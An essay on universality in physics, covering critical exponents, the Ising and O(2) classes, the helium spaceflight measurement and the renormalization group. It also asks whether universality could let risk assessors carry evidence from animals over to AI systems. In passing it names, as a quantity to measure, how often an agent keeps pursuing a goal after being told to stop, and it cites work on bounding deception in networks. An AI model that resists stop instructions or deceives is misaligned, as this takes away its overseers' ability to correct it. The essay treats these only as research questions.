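# Universality in physics, and whether it supports treating AI systems and living agents alike

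## What universality means and what is being asked about AI

In physics, universality means that systems with different small-scale make-up show the same large-scale behaviour, down to the same numbers. The best-understood cases occur near certain phase transitions, and the usual example pairs water with a magnet.

Water boils at a higher temperature when it is under higher pressure. As temperature and pressure rise along the boiling line, the difference in density between the liquid and its less dense vapour shrinks, reaching zero at about 374 °C and 218 atmospheres. Beyond that point there is only one fluid. In a uniaxial magnet, the atoms of a crystal have small magnetic moments that point one way or the other along a single axis. When the crystal is cold, most of the moments point the same way, which magnetizes it. Heat disorders them, and the magnetization falls to zero at the Curie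 temperature.

Water molecules move about and attract one another electrically, while the moments in the magnet stay on fixed sites and interact through the quantum mechanics of their electrons. Yet the density difference and the magnetization both shrink to zero as a power of the distance to the critical temperature, and *Universality in Few-body Systems with Large Scattering Length* gives the same power, 0.325, for liquid–gas systems and for the magnet.

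Thomas Andrews introduced the term "critical point" in 1869, for carbon dioxide at about 31 °C and 73 atmospheres, and Pierre Curie found the corresponding point in iron in 1895, as *Introduction to renormalization* recounts. Curie noticed the likeness between the two, but physicists discovered the numerical agreement only in the twentieth century. Rodriguez (2021), in *Idealizations and Analogies*, dates the technical use of "universality" to the early 1970s, after the physicist Leo Kadanoff proposed the regularity as a hypothesis at a summer school in 1970.

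### Order parameter, critical exponent and correlation length

A phase is a form of matter with its own characteristic properties, such as liquid, vapour or the magnetized state of a crystal. A phase transition is a change from one phase to another as some control, usually temperature or pressure, passes a particular value. Many transitions involve a jump, as when water boils at ordinary pressure and its density falls at once by a factor of about 1,600. In a continuous transition, the difference between the phases shrinks to zero without a jump, and the setting at which it reaches zero is called the critical point.

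Physicists track such a transition with an order parameter, a quantity that is zero in one phase and non-zero in the other. For the magnet it is the magnetization. For water it is the density of the liquid minus the density at the critical point. Just below the critical temperature Tc, the order parameter m follows the law

m ~ |t|^β, where t = (T − Tc)/Tc.

Here t is the distance from the critical temperature as a fraction of that temperature, β is a critical exponent, and "~" means that the two sides get closer to being exactly proportional as t approaches zero.

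The exponent β determines how fast the order parameter vanishes. If water warms from 5.2 degrees below its critical temperature of 647 kelvin to 0.65 degrees below it, |t| falls from 0.008 to 0.001. With β = 0.325, the order parameter drops to 51 per cent of its earlier value. A uniaxial magnet with a critical temperature of 80 kelvin would show the same drop between 0.64 and 0.08 degrees below it. A mean-field model, in which each unit responds only to the average of all the others, gives β = 1/2. The order parameter would then drop to 35 per cent, a difference that careful measurement can detect.

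The specific heat varies with its own exponent, α, and the compressibility of the fluid, or the magnet's response to a weak field, varies with an exponent γ. Equations such as α + 2β + γ = 2, which Rodriguez gives, relate the exponents and leave only two of them independent.

The correlation length is the distance over which parts of a system are statistically correlated. In a fluid, it measures how far away a chance excess of density in one place makes another excess more likely. In a magnet, it measures the same kind of correlation between magnetic moments. The correlation length grows without limit as the critical point approaches, with an exponent of 0.63 in both systems, so moving eight times closer, as in the example above, makes it about 3.7 times longer. This growth suggests why the materials behave alike. *Universality versus nonuniversality in asymmetric fluid criticality* (2013)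 gives the standard argument that, near the critical point, the correlation length far exceeds the range of the forces between molecules, so the details of those forces cease to matter. The renormalization group, a method of repeatedly coarse-graining and rescaling a description, turns this argument into a calculation.

A universality class is the set of systems that share a fixed point of this procedure, a description that coarse-graining and rescaling leave unchanged. Systems in the same class therefore have the same critical exponents. For systems with short-range forces, the class depends essentially on the number of dimensions of space and the number of components of the order parameter. Density and magnetization along one axis are both single numbers, so three-dimensional fluids and magnets with these order parameters belong to the same class. So do some alloys of two metals, whose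 order parameter measures how regularly the two kinds of atom alternate.

Iron is not in the same universality class as water and uniaxial magnets, because its moments can point in any direction in space, which gives its order parameter three components. According to *Quantum phase transitions*, iron shares its critical exponents with nickel, although the two metals differ in electronic structure and have very different Curie temperatures. A uniaxial magnet's critical exponents match those of water rather than those of iron, so outward resemblance is a poor guide to class membership.

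### What differs within a class

Members of one class can differ in almost everything else. Xenon and neon are both noble gases in water's class, yet Rodriguez gives their critical temperatures as 17 °C and −229 °C. The size of the effect also differs, because the full law is m = a|t|^β and the multiplier a depends on the material. This multiplier cancels out of the percentages above because they compare each substance with itself.

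The agreement also weakens away from the critical point. *Critical Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory* (Pelissetto and Vicari, 2002) matches density in fluids to magnetization in magnets, and compressibility to magnetic susceptibility, but only near the critical point. Even there, the match holds only for the leading behaviour. Reversing the field on a magnet exactly reverses its magnetization, but fluids have no such symmetry, so they show small corrections that magnets lack.

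Systems in the same universality class can still change differently over time. The total mass of a fluid stays constant, so an excess of density in one place can disappear only by moving elsewhere, whereas a moment in a magnet can flip. *Universality versus nonuniversality in asymmetric fluid criticality* notes that this difference affects the dynamics of the transition. Water and a uniaxial magnet can therefore have the same static exponents but relax differently after a disturbance. They are in the same class only with respect to particular quantities, such as these exponents.

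### Universality, multiple realizability and robustness

Outside this setting, people use "universality" much more freely. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, lists four meanings, from "many different systems exhibit the same phenomenon" to the existence of a common mathematical function, and treats the renormalization-group sense as a rigorous version available for some physical systems. Bar-Yam (2016), in *Universality*, does not require critical exponents and counts the spots and stripes on animal skins as universal patterns. The discussion below needs to keep three ideas separate.

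In the technical sense, universality means that different materials share the same numbers, such as exponents, for a known reason, and that reason matters as much as the numbers. Gravity and the electric force both weaken as the inverse square of distance, so they share an exponent of −2. Rodriguez reports that Kenneth Wilson, who developed the renormalization group, distinguished this "trivial" universality from the critical kind. A matching exponent is therefore evidence that two systems belong to the same universality class, but does not establish it.

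Multiple realizability is the thesis, from the philosophy of mind, that one higher-level kind can be made of many different lower-level kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives pain as the standard example. Brain states might realize it in humans, electronic states in a suitably programmed computer, and green slime in imagined extraterrestrials. The thesis doesn't imply that the different realizations share a common number, or that they are stable under small changes. A mousetrap can be made of wood or steel and still fail if its spring is slightly weak. The encyclopedia also separates multiple realizability, which concerns what could exist, from multiple realization, which concerns actual cases. Even if silicon could in principle realize fear, that would not be evidence that any existing machine does.

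Robustness, in the loose sense, means that an outcome does not depend much on details. McKenzie's example is an elementary superconductor, which stays superconducting when it contains non-magnetic impurities. *On the Universality of Hawking Radiation* (Gryb, Palacios and Thébault, 2018) uses "robustness" for insensitivity to microscopic variation within one type of system and "universality" for insensitivity to differences between types. There can therefore be excellent evidence for robustness and none for universality. If twenty language models from different developers all behaved alike in some test, that would show robustness across language models, but not whether a crow or a chimpanzee would behave the same way.

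Near a critical point, a single mathematical argument shows that the microscopic details of water are irrelevant and so is the difference between water and a magnet. Gryb and colleagues call this integration and regard it as the main strength of the physicists' case. In *Explaining Universality*, Batterman likewise requires both that different systems behave similarly and that their large-scale behaviour stay stable when their small-scale structure changes.

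### The question about AI

Neural networks run on silicon chips, and engineers set their numerical weights by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce a measured error. Animals are made of cells, and natural selection shaped their nervous systems. Whether the two are the same kind of thing depends on which properties we compare.

Evans, Hangleiter and Thébault (2021) give useful definitions in *How to engineer a quantum wavefunction*, which discusses experiments where cold atoms, held in place by laser light, stand in for superconductors. Two systems are of the same material type if they have the same composition. They are of the same empirical type, for a stated range of conditions and set of measurements, if equivalent measurements give similar results. They are of the same universality type if they differ in material but give similar results, and the similarity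 does not depend on the difference in material.

The question for AI is whether a network trained by gradient descent and an evolved animal give the same result when a named quantity is measured by a stated procedure over a stated range of conditions, and whether they would still agree if the details of either changed. The quantity might be the exponent that relates the size of bursts of activity to their frequency, the rate at which members of a group adopt the majority's choice, or the share of trials in which an agent keeps pursuing a goal after an instruction to stop. Agreement on one of these quantities would not establish agreement on the others, just as matching static exponents in water and a magnet do not show that their dynamics match. Evans and colleagues point out that two systems can share a universality type without sharing a universality class in the renormalization-group sense,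 so a weaker form of agreement is possible even where no critical point exists.

Risk assessors can test an AI system in the laboratory, but not under many of the conditions that matter most, such as years of operation among millions of other agents. They also can't test a more capable version that nobody has built. Biologists have long records of how animals compete, deceive rivals and respond to threats. If animals and AI systems were in one class for the relevant quantity, assessors could use those records as evidence about AI systems. Experiments on AI systems, which are easy to copy and restart, might also provide evidence about animals.

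Physicists face a similar problem with black holes. Theory predicts that black holes emit faint thermal radiation, Hawking radiation, which nobody has detected from a real one. Experimenters instead build fluids in which sound cannot escape from a region of fast flow, because the equations for the sound match those for the radiation. Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2016), in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, asked when a result E in the fluid should raise confidence in a model M of the black hole. Their answer is that matching equations are not enough. Without a further argument the two are probabilistically independent, and P(M|E) = P(M). Confidence moves only through a shared premise X, here that physics at extremely high frequencies does not significantly affect the radiation. In their set-up the gain comes to

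P(M|E) − P(M) = [P(X|E) − P(X)] × [P(M|X) − P(M|not X)].

An invented example shows the size of the effect. Let E be a finding in animals, M the corresponding claim about an AI system, and X the premise that the quantity in question does not depend on the differences between them. Suppose an assessor gives X a probability of 0.2, gives M a probability of 0.8 if X is true and 0.3 if it is false, and expects E with probability 0.8 if X is true and 0.4 if it is false. Before the finding, M has a probability of 0.40. Afterwards, the probability of X rises to 0.33 and that of M to 0.47, a modest gain. If the assessor had ruled out X from the start, the finding would not have changed the probability of M, however striking the resemblance between the animals and the AI system. The main task is therefore to find reasons to believe X.

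How much such inferences can establish is disputed. *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* (2018) argues that the key difference between analogue and ordinary experiments is that nobody can reach the target of an analogue experiment. *On the Limits of Experimental Knowledge* (2019) replies that ordinary experiments also support claims about things nobody can reach. AI is an easier case in one way, because researchers can test today's systems directly and only some of the conditions of interest are out of reach.

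Several kinds of evidence bear on X. Measurements of critical exponents are the closest to physics. *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains* (2025) assigns two kinds of artificial network to two different universality classes and links the results to findings in living brains. Rizi (2025), in *What is emergence, after all?*, allows that thought might arise in either neurons or silicon, provided there is enough evidence that it results from well-defined critical phenomena. Other work compares the internal representations of brains and networks. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a proposal, called "Universality", that both converge on the same representations, but this proposal concerns shared structure and involves no critical exponent. Other work includes experiments on how language-model agents behave, singly and in groups, and arguments that anything that pursues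 goals or undergoes selection will run into certain conflicts, whatever it is made of.

Some AI safety researchers want a more limited result. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) propose using the renormalization group to bound how much the fine detail inside a network can affect a behaviour that matters for safety, such as deception. Such a bound would be useful even for a network that shared a universality class with no other system. They see no fundamental reason why neural networks must have the fixed points that universality requires, and they consider it unclear how close to a fixed point a network would have to be to belong to a class.

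## Measured and computed exponents in fluids, magnets and helium

Physicists knew that fluids resemble one another long before anyone compared them with magnets. In 1873 Johannes Diderik van der Waals proposed an equation for a fluid whose molecules take up room and attract one another:

(p + a/v²)(v − b) = RT.

Here p is the pressure, v the volume of one mole, T the temperature and R a constant that is the same for every fluid. The other two constants depend on the substance: a reflects the attraction between its molecules and b the room they take up. Dividing p, v and T by their values at the critical point removes both, and the equation becomes

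(p′ + 3/v′²)(3v′ − 1) = 8T′.

According to the law of corresponding states, which van der Waals published in 1880, every fluid should follow the same equation once its pressure, volume and temperature are expressed as fractions of their critical values.

The equation also predicts that, just below the critical temperature, the densities of liquid and vapour differ by 4|t|^(1/2) times the critical density. The exponent 1/2 is the mean-field value, since van der Waals's equation is in effect a mean-field model.

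In 1945 the chemist Edward Guggenheim plotted the liquid and vapour densities of eight substances: neon, argon, krypton, xenon, nitrogen, oxygen, carbon monoxide and methane. He divided each density and temperature by its critical value, and the points fell close to a single curve. The law of corresponding states held well, but the curve differed from the one van der Waals's equation predicts. The difference between the liquid and vapour densities, divided by the critical density, followed 3.5|t|^(1/3), where |t| is the fractional distance below the critical temperature. At one per cent below the critical temperature, Guggenheim's formula gives 0.75, while van der Waals's equation gives 0.40.

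Guggenheim's plot is good evidence against the mean-field exponent but weaker evidence for universality. All eight substances have small, simple molecules, and the forces between those molecules differ mainly in strength and range. Rescaling should therefore bring these fluids onto one curve whether or not anything special happens at a critical point. They also share the multiplier 3.5, which universality does not require. Many of the points lie far below the critical temperature, where a simple power law is only approximate. Testing universality requires systems with less in common, measured much closer to their critical points.

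### Fluids, mixtures and uniaxial magnets

Later experimenters measured exponents in single fluids, uniaxial magnets and binary fluids. A binary fluid is a pair of liquids that mix completely on one side of a critical temperature and separate into two layers on the other. Its order parameter is the difference in composition between the layers. All three systems belong to the three-dimensional Ising class, named after a model in which each site on a lattice has the value +1 or −1 and neighbouring sites have lower energy when their values match.

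The comparison below uses two exponents, ν and η. ν is the exponent of the correlation length, and η sets how correlations fall with distance r at the critical point, as 1/r^(1+η) in three dimensions. Together they determine the exponent of the order parameter through β = ν(1 + η)/2, a relation that holds for this class but not for mean-field models.

*Conformal bootstrap* (Slava Rychkov, 2025) compares a rough summary of the laboratory measurements with the results of three calculation methods. The most precise values come from *Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor* (Chang, Dommes and colleagues, 2024), which also lists earlier bootstrap results and a newer simulation.

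| Method | η | ν | Given by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field model | 0 | 0.5 | textbook value |
| Experiments on fluids, mixtures and magnets | 0.04 ± 0.01 | 0.63 ± 0.01 | Rychkov |
| Renormalization group | 0.0362 ± 0.0006 | 0.6292 ± 0.0005 | Rychkov |
| Monte Carlo, earlier | 0.03627 ± 0.00010 | 0.63002 ± 0.00010 | Rychkov |
| Monte Carlo, newer | 0.036284 ± 0.000040 | 0.62998 ± 0.00005 | Chang and colleagues |
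| Bootstrap, earlier | 0.0362978 ± 0.0000020 | 0.6299710 ± 0.0000040 | Chang and colleagues |
| Bootstrap, 2024 | 0.036297612 ± 0.000000048 | 0.62997097 ± 0.00000012 | Chang and colleagues |

The last row implies β = 0.3264, close to Guggenheim's 1/3 and far from 1/2. The experiments agree with every calculation and clearly rule out the mean-field value of ν. They are by far the least precise entries, with an error in ν about 80,000 times that of the newest bootstrap result. The measurements are about twenty years old, and Rychkov calls their accuracy "not outstanding".

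Gravity is one reason, because a fluid becomes extremely compressible near its critical point and its own weight makes it denser at the bottom. In a sample of xenon only one millimetre high, this distorts the results once |t| falls below about 0.0001, or 0.03 degrees from the critical temperature. Lipa, Nissen and colleagues (2003), in *Specific Heat of Liquid Helium in Zero Gravity very near the Lambda Point*, consider measurements made farther from the critical point than this only weak support for the theory, because correction terms shift the exponents. Experimenters who took sulphur hexafluoride into orbit got about ten times closer to the critical temperature than others had on the ground. The fluid's slow return to equilibrium seems to have prevented them from getting closer still.

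### How simulation and bootstrap each obtain a number

A Monte Carlo simulation uses random numbers to generate typical states of a lattice model. For the Ising model, a simple program picks a site and calculates how much the energy would change if the site's value were reversed. The program reverses the value if the energy would fall, and does so with probability e^(−ΔE/kT) if the energy would rise by ΔE, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. After many steps, each state turns up as often as it would in a real system at that temperature, and the program averages the magnetization and other quantities over these states.

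A computer can hold only a finite lattice, which limits how far the correlation length can grow. Researchers therefore simulate lattices of several sizes and study how the results change. Near the critical temperature, the slope of certain ratios plotted against temperature grows as L^(1/ν), where L is the number of sites along one edge. If doubling L triples the slope, ν is 0.63. The error comes partly from random scatter and partly from lattices too small to follow the power law exactly. Martin Hasenbusch, whose simulations supply the earlier Monte Carlo row above, reduced the second part by adjusting the lattice model so that the leading correction to the power law nearly disappears.

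The simulated lattice contains no molecules, so its agreement with fluids is itself evidence of universality.

The conformal bootstrap starts from general conditions that correlations at a critical point should satisfy, and does not use a lattice. One condition is that the correlations look the same at every scale. A stronger condition, conformal invariance, requires them to keep their form under transformations that preserve angles but may stretch some regions more than others.

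Rychkov (2020), in *Conformal bootstrap and the λ-point specific heat experimental anomaly*, explains the method. A critical system has many fluctuating quantities, or fields, such as the local magnetization σ and the local energy ε. Each field has a scaling dimension Δ, which means that the correlation between its values at two points falls as 1/r^(2Δ). The critical exponents follow from these dimensions:

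η = 2Δ_σ − 1 and ν = 1/(3 − Δ_ε).

Two fields at nearby points can be replaced by a sum of single fields. A correlation among four points can therefore be calculated in two ways, by pairing point 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, or by pairing 2 with 3 and 1 with 4. Both must give the same answer, which rules out most choices of scaling dimensions.

An early result of Rychkov and Riccardo Rattazzi, from August 2006, shows how the exclusion works. While studying a four-dimensional problem in particle physics, they rewrote the condition as a sum of known functions, each with a positive coefficient, that had to equal 1 everywhere. The functions could not all curve upward at the midpoint, because their sum would then curve upward too, and a constant has no curvature. Only fields with no spin and a dimension below about 3.6 gave functions that curved downward, so the theory had to contain at least one such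 field.

Modern programs search for contradictions of this kind among many more conditions. In 2014 Filip Kos, David Poland and David Simmons-Duffin assumed that only two of the fields without spin, σ and ε, could drive the system away from its critical point. In a magnet, σ corresponds to an applied magnetic field and ε to a change of temperature. The values that produced no contradiction formed a small closed region, or "island", around the Ising exponents. Chang and colleagues made the island 40 to 50 times smaller by adding correlations involving the stress tensor, a field that describes energy and momentum.

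Unlike a simulation's error bar, a bootstrap error bar is therefore the size of the region not yet excluded, and further conditions can only shrink it. The calculation's main inputs are the number of dimensions, the symmetry and the number of fields that can drive the system away from criticality. It uses no description of any material, which strongly supports the idea that facts like these determine the exponents.

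Two gaps remain. Rychkov noted in 2020 that nobody had derived the bootstrap's assumptions from the basic postulates of statistical mechanics. The bootstrap also allows a second, larger region of values outside the island. That region contains other theories, and nobody has shown that only one theory fits the definition of the Ising class. The belief that there is only one rests on the agreement between exponents measured in different materials.

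### The helium experiment

The most precise measurement of a critical exponent comes from helium. Below the lambda point, at about 2.18 kelvin, liquid helium becomes a superfluid and flows without friction. Its order parameter is a quantum wave function with two components, which puts it in the O(2) class with magnets whose moments can point in any direction within a plane. *Bootstrap and Amplitudes* (2020) gives the exponent ν as about 0.67 in this class, compared with 0.63 for water.

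Helium suits such measurements unusually well because its compressibility grows only weakly near the transition and the superfluid is almost free of temperature differences. On Earth, gravity still limits them. The liquid's weight raises the pressure toward the bottom, and the transition temperature depends on pressure, so different depths change phase at different temperatures. The spread is about 1.3 microkelvin per centimetre of height. Reducing it to one nanokelvin would take a layer only a hundredth of a millimetre thick, but the correlation length grows so large near the transition that helium in such a thin layer would no longer behave like a bulk liquid.

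Lipa and colleagues avoided this dilemma by flying a larger sample on the space shuttle Columbia in October 1992. They sealed about 0.8 moles of helium in a spherical copper cavity 3.5 centimetres across and surrounded it with several stages of temperature control. Their thermometers used a salt whose magnetization depends strongly on temperature, and superconducting sensors that could detect temperature changes of less than a nanokelvin. They measured the specific heat by supplying a known pulse of energy and recording the temperature rise.

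The flight lasted about ten days and produced 1,752 values from 876 pulses. Cosmic rays heated the thermometers and made them five to eight times noisier than on the ground. The team removed the largest spikes, corrected for the average heating and discarded data taken just after the shuttle had crossed the radiation zone over the South Atlantic. They got to within 2 nanokelvin of the transition, about one part in a billion of its temperature, and saw no sign of the rounding that gravity causes on Earth, which had spanned about 5 microkelvin in ground tests of the same apparatus.

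To extract the exponent α, they fitted the data below the transition with

C = (A/α)|t|^(−α) × (1 + a|t|^Δ + b|t|^(2Δ)) + B,

where C is the specific heat. The terms with a and b are corrections that fade near the transition, and the team fixed Δ, here an exponent for those corrections, at its theoretical value of 0.529. The result was α = −0.0127 ± 0.0003. Through the relation α = 2 − 3ν, this gives ν = 0.6709 ± 0.0001.

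Because α is negative, the specific heat should rise to a finite peak, but it does so extremely slowly. With the fitted values, the formula gives about 119 joules per mole per kelvin at the lower end of the fitted range, where |t| is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, and 460 at the transition. Most of the rise occurs closer to the transition than even this experiment could measure, so the estimate of α depends on small details in the shape of the curve over the measured range.

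### The disagreement with theory

In 2003 the measurement seemed to agree with theory, because it fell between two recent predictions of α, −0.0146 ± 0.0008 and −0.0113 ± 0.0010. The disagreement appeared as simulations improved. By 2019 Hasenbusch had obtained ν = 0.67169 ± 0.00007, which corresponds to α = −0.0151. Renormalization-group calculations could not resolve the disagreement, because their result, ν = 0.6703 ± 0.0015, was compatible with both the measured and the simulated values.

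*Carving out OPE space and precise O(2) model critical exponents* (Chester, Landry and colleagues, 2019) then used the bootstrap to obtain ν = 0.67175 ± 0.00010, or α = −0.0153, in a calculation that took about a million processor-hours. The simulation and bootstrap results agree. Both differ from the measured ν by only about 0.1 per cent, but that is about eight times the experiment's stated error.

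Rychkov concludes in a 2020 commentary that an error in the theory of the O(2) model is no longer a viable explanation. That seems right, since simulation and bootstrap have different sources of error. The remaining explanations are a mistake in the measurement or its analysis, or a physical effect in helium that the model leaves out.

The history of the analysis suggests a mistake. An earlier analysis of data from the same flight gave α = −0.0105 ± 0.0004 after the team corrected a computing error. About nine-tenths of the later shift to −0.0127 came from a better formula for calibrating the thermometers. That one change moved the result by about five times its stated error, nearly as much as the remaining gap between the measured and computed values. *New Developments in the Numerical Conformal Bootstrap* (2023) suggests a new statistical analysis to check whether the experimental error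 was underestimated.

However, the analysis choices that Lipa and colleagues tested do not close the gap. They changed one of the correction terms, narrowed the temperature range, shifted the transition by one nanokelvin and left out the strongest or the weakest pulses. Each time, α stayed between −0.0125 and −0.0133. A larger change in the formula might matter more. In *Interpretation of experimental data near λ-transition point in liquid helium*, Kaupužs fitted the flight data with both the standard theory and a rival that includes a logarithmic correction, and found the two curves almost indistinguishable. Kaupužs helped develop the rival theory, and this result is little reason to accept it, but the result does suggest that a good fit, even over this range, cannot by itself show that the formula is correct.

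Other measurements on helium make it harder to attribute the disagreement with theory to a simple mistake in the flight data. The density of the superfluid part should vanish with the exponent ν, and an experiment that measured it through temperature waves gave 0.6705 ± 0.0006. This is also lower than the theoretical value, by about two error bars. Lipa and colleagues warn that those error bars may be too small, because the data depart systematically from the fitted curve. Universality also requires α to stay the same when the pressure changes or helium-3 is mixed in. Earlier experiments under those conditions gave about −0.025, which the team considered not entirely compatible with the results for pure helium at low pressure.

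*Conformal field theory for particle physicists* (2022) called for a new experiment, and Rychkov said in 2025 that one was still needed. If an experiment with new thermometers gave α near −0.0153, the 1992 result would almost certainly be wrong, and helium would support universality to nearly four digits of ν. A second result near −0.0127 would make an instrumental fault unlikely. Physicists would then have to look for a missing effect in helium, or for corrections that persist at a billionth of the transition temperature. Measurements at several pressures would help distinguish these possibilities, since the exponent should not change with pressure but the size of the corrections can.

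The cost of returning to orbit is the main obstacle to an independent check. In 2003 the team thought such a check was unlikely for quite some time, although thermometers on a later flight had been less affected by cosmic rays.

### What a matching exponent can show

The gap in ν between neighbouring classes is about fifty times the disagreement over helium. The bootstrap gives ν = 0.630 for the Ising class and 0.672 for the O(2) class. For the class of iron, *New Developments in the Numerical Conformal Bootstrap* reports a scaling dimension that corresponds to 0.712. An experiment with an error of 0.01 can distinguish these three classes, so even the less precise measurements on fluids and magnets are informative. An error of 0.05 would be too large, whether the exponent is measured in a fluid, a magnet, a brain or a neural network.

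The range of the data matters as much as the error bar. Suppose that an order parameter follows |t|^0.326 × (1 + |t|^0.5), an invented but realistic form. A simple power law fitted around |t| = 0.01 would give an exponent of about 0.37, and one fitted around |t| = 0.0001 would give about 0.33. Both fits might look excellent, but only the second is close to the true value of 0.326. The helium data cover more than seven factors of ten in |t|. A millimetre of xenon gives about two factors of ten between |t| = 0.01 and the point where gravity interferes.

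Even a close match can be misleading, because different classes sometimes have almost the same exponents. Bootstrap calculations have confirmed that iron's class is unstable when a cubic crystal favours certain directions. The system then moves toward a separate "cubic" class, whose exponents are so similar that measurements accurate to two decimal places could not distinguish them. The effect is tiny in iron, but it matters in some crystals that change shape as they cool. Theory puts lanthanum aluminate in the cubic class, but predicts that strontium titanate, which has the same cubic structure before the change, changes shape abruptly and has no critical point at that transition.

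## How the renormalization group explains universality

In most materials, large-scale behaviour depends little on atomic details because atomic fluctuations average out. The equations of hydrodynamics, for example, describe a river using its density and viscosity, without tracking molecules. Wilson's Nobel lecture, *The Renormalization Group and Critical Phenomena* (1982), contrasts such cases with critical points, where fluctuations persist at every size. Near water's critical point, drops of liquid and bubbles of vapour mix at all sizes from the visible down to the atomic. Those about a micron across scatter light so strongly that the fluid turns milky.

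The physicist Lev Landau had assumed that only fluctuations on the atomic scale matter. He wrote the free energy of a magnet, the quantity that is lowest in equilibrium, as

F = V(RM² + UM⁴).

Here V is the volume, M the magnetization, U a positive constant, and R a number proportional to T − Tc. Below the critical temperature R is negative and the minimum lies at M² = −R/(2U), so M grows as the square root of the distance from Tc. This square root is the mean-field exponent of 1/2, which the measurements rule out. Landau's formula leaves out the larger fluctuations, but a calculation that includes them all at once has far too many interdependent variables. The renormalization group handles the fluctuations one size at a time, starting with the smallest.

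### Kadanoff's blocks

Kadanoff (1966), in *Scaling Laws for Ising Models Near Tc*, took the first step with the Ising model, whose +1 and −1 values physicists call spins. He divided the lattice into cells with L sites along each edge, where L was large but much smaller than the correlation length. He assumed that the spins in a cell mostly line up, so a single value of +1 or −1 can represent the cell. He also assumed that each cell interacts only with its nearest neighbours, through a single coupling strength.

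Under these assumptions the cells form another Ising model, with its own temperature and magnetic field. The correlation length is L times shorter when measured in cells than when measured in sites, so the model of cells must be farther from its critical point. If t is the fractional distance from the critical temperature for the sites and t′ the distance for the cells, then

t′ = L^(1/ν) t.

With ν = 0.63, a model of cells ten sites wide is about 39 times as far from its critical point as the original.

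The free energy gives a second relation. In d dimensions each cell contains L^d sites, so the part of the free energy per site that produces the transition satisfies f(t) = L^(−d) f(L^(1/ν) t). The only power of |t| that satisfies this for every allowed L is |t|^(dν). Specific heat is the second derivative of the free energy with respect to temperature, so it varies as |t|^(dν−2), and therefore α = 2 − dν. With d = 3, this relation converted the helium measurement of α into a value of ν.

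Kadanoff obtained seven such relations among nine exponents, although he considered one more doubtful than the rest. They agree exactly with the two-dimensional Ising model, which Lars Onsager solved in 1944. Its exponents include α = 0, β = 1/8, γ = 7/4 and ν = 1. In three dimensions, Kadanoff found a set of exponents that satisfied all seven relations and matched the numerical results of the time to within about two and a half standard deviations.

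The argument does not give the value of ν or show why two materials should share it. Its weakest part is the use of a single coupling between cells. Two neighbouring cubes with ten sites along each edge meet at a face with a hundred pairs of spins, and near the critical point those spins fluctuate on many scales, so one number cannot in general describe how the cubes affect each other.

### Wilson's space of descriptions

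Kenneth Wilson came to the problem from quantum field theory, where he had solved a simplified model by eliminating the highest energies first. In the summer of 1966 he realized that the idea should apply to critical points, and colleagues told him that Kadanoff had already proposed it. In *Renormalization group and critical phenomena* (1971) he rewrote Kadanoff's picture as differential equations and considered a generalization with a new kind of variable, which he called "irrelevant".

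The full method allows every possible coupling instead of assuming that one is enough, because removing spins can create new couplings. Suppose we remove half the spins from a square lattice, in the pattern of the black squares on a chessboard, by summing over both values of each. The lecture notes *The Niemeijer–van Leeuwen Cumulant Approximation* explain that this sum leaves the four neighbours of each removed spin interacting with one another, including across the diagonals, and adds a term that involves all four at once. If the original coupling has its critical value of 0.441, the new nearest neighbours have a coupling of 0.275, diagonal pairs have 0.137, and groups of four have −0.036. Each further round of removal adds more couplings over longer distances, without limit.

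A description of a material is therefore a point in a space with infinitely many dimensions, one for each possible coupling. Each renormalization step first coarse-grains the description. *Universality and RG Explanations* (Batterman, 2017) illustrates this with a rule that divides 81 spins into nine blocks of nine and gives each block the direction of most of its spins. The step then rescales lengths so that the new lattice has the same spacing as the old one. This moves the description to another point in the space, and repeated steps trace a path, or flow.

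A step that doubles the lattice spacing halves the correlation length measured in lattice spacings. A fixed point doesn't change under the step, so its correlation length must be zero or infinite, the only values that stay the same when halved. Fixed points with zero correlation length describe trivial states, such as complete disorder, while those with infinite correlation length describe critical points.

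Nickel and iron, or water and xenon, start at different points in this space because their microscopic interactions differ. If their critical points flow to the same fixed point, their descriptions and large-scale behaviour become more alike with each step. A universality class therefore consists of the systems that share a fixed point. Wilson hypothesised that one fixed point governs liquid–gas, magnetic and alloy transitions, which would explain the measured exponents.

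### Relevant, irrelevant and marginal parameters

The exponents come from the flow near the fixed point. There, a small departure from it follows an approximately linear rule, and certain combinations of couplings change by a constant factor at each step. If the step enlarges the lattice spacing by a factor b, we can write this constant as b^y.

The departure grows when y is positive and shrinks when y is negative, and the parameter is called relevant in the first case and irrelevant in the second. When y = 0, the parameter is marginal. The linear rule then doesn't determine whether the departure grows, shrinks or stays the same, and any change is slow.

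The lecture course *Statistical Mechanics I* (2025) derives the exponent ν from one renormalization step. Let δ be the distance from the critical temperature. The step multiplies δ by b^y and divides the correlation length by b. Since the correlation length varies as δ^(−ν), we have (b^y)^(−ν) = 1/b, and so ν = 1/y. The exponent depends on how the transformation behaves near the fixed point, not on the starting material, so every material that reaches the same fixed point has the same ν.

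To reach a critical point, an experimenter has to set one control for each relevant parameter. For a uniaxial magnet, the two controls are temperature and applied field. For water, they are temperature and pressure, which is why its critical point is a single point on a chart of temperature against pressure. The other parameters are irrelevant or have no effect on the exponents, so the experimenter doesn't need to adjust details such as the shape of a water molecule.

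### Coins, dice and the central limit theorem

According to the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent random quantities with the same distribution approaches a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution once we centre and rescale it. The quantities can have almost any distribution, as long as its variance is finite. *Renormalization Group and Probability Theory* treats the theorem as a renormalization problem in which we can calculate every step exactly.

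The step adds two independent copies of a quantity and divides the result by √2. Ten steps combine 1,024 copies. *Symmetry and Generalisation in Neural Approximations of Renormalisation Transformations* (Ashworth, Liò and Caso, 2025) uses this step to test what small neural networks can learn, and expresses it in terms of cumulants, a series of numbers that describe a distribution. The first cumulant is the mean and the second is the variance. The third measures lopsidedness, and the fourth reflects how heavy the tails are compared with a Gaussian's. All cumulants beyond the second are zero for a Gaussian.

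Cumulants of independent quantities add, so combining two copies doubles each one. Dividing by √2 then divides the nth cumulant by 2^(n/2). Together these give

κₙ′ = 2^(1−n/2) κₙ.

The mean grows by a factor of 1.414, the variance stays the same, the third cumulant shrinks to 0.707 of its value and the fourth to half. The mean is therefore relevant, the variance marginal and all higher cumulants irrelevant. Because the variance never changes, each value of it has its own Gaussian fixed point.

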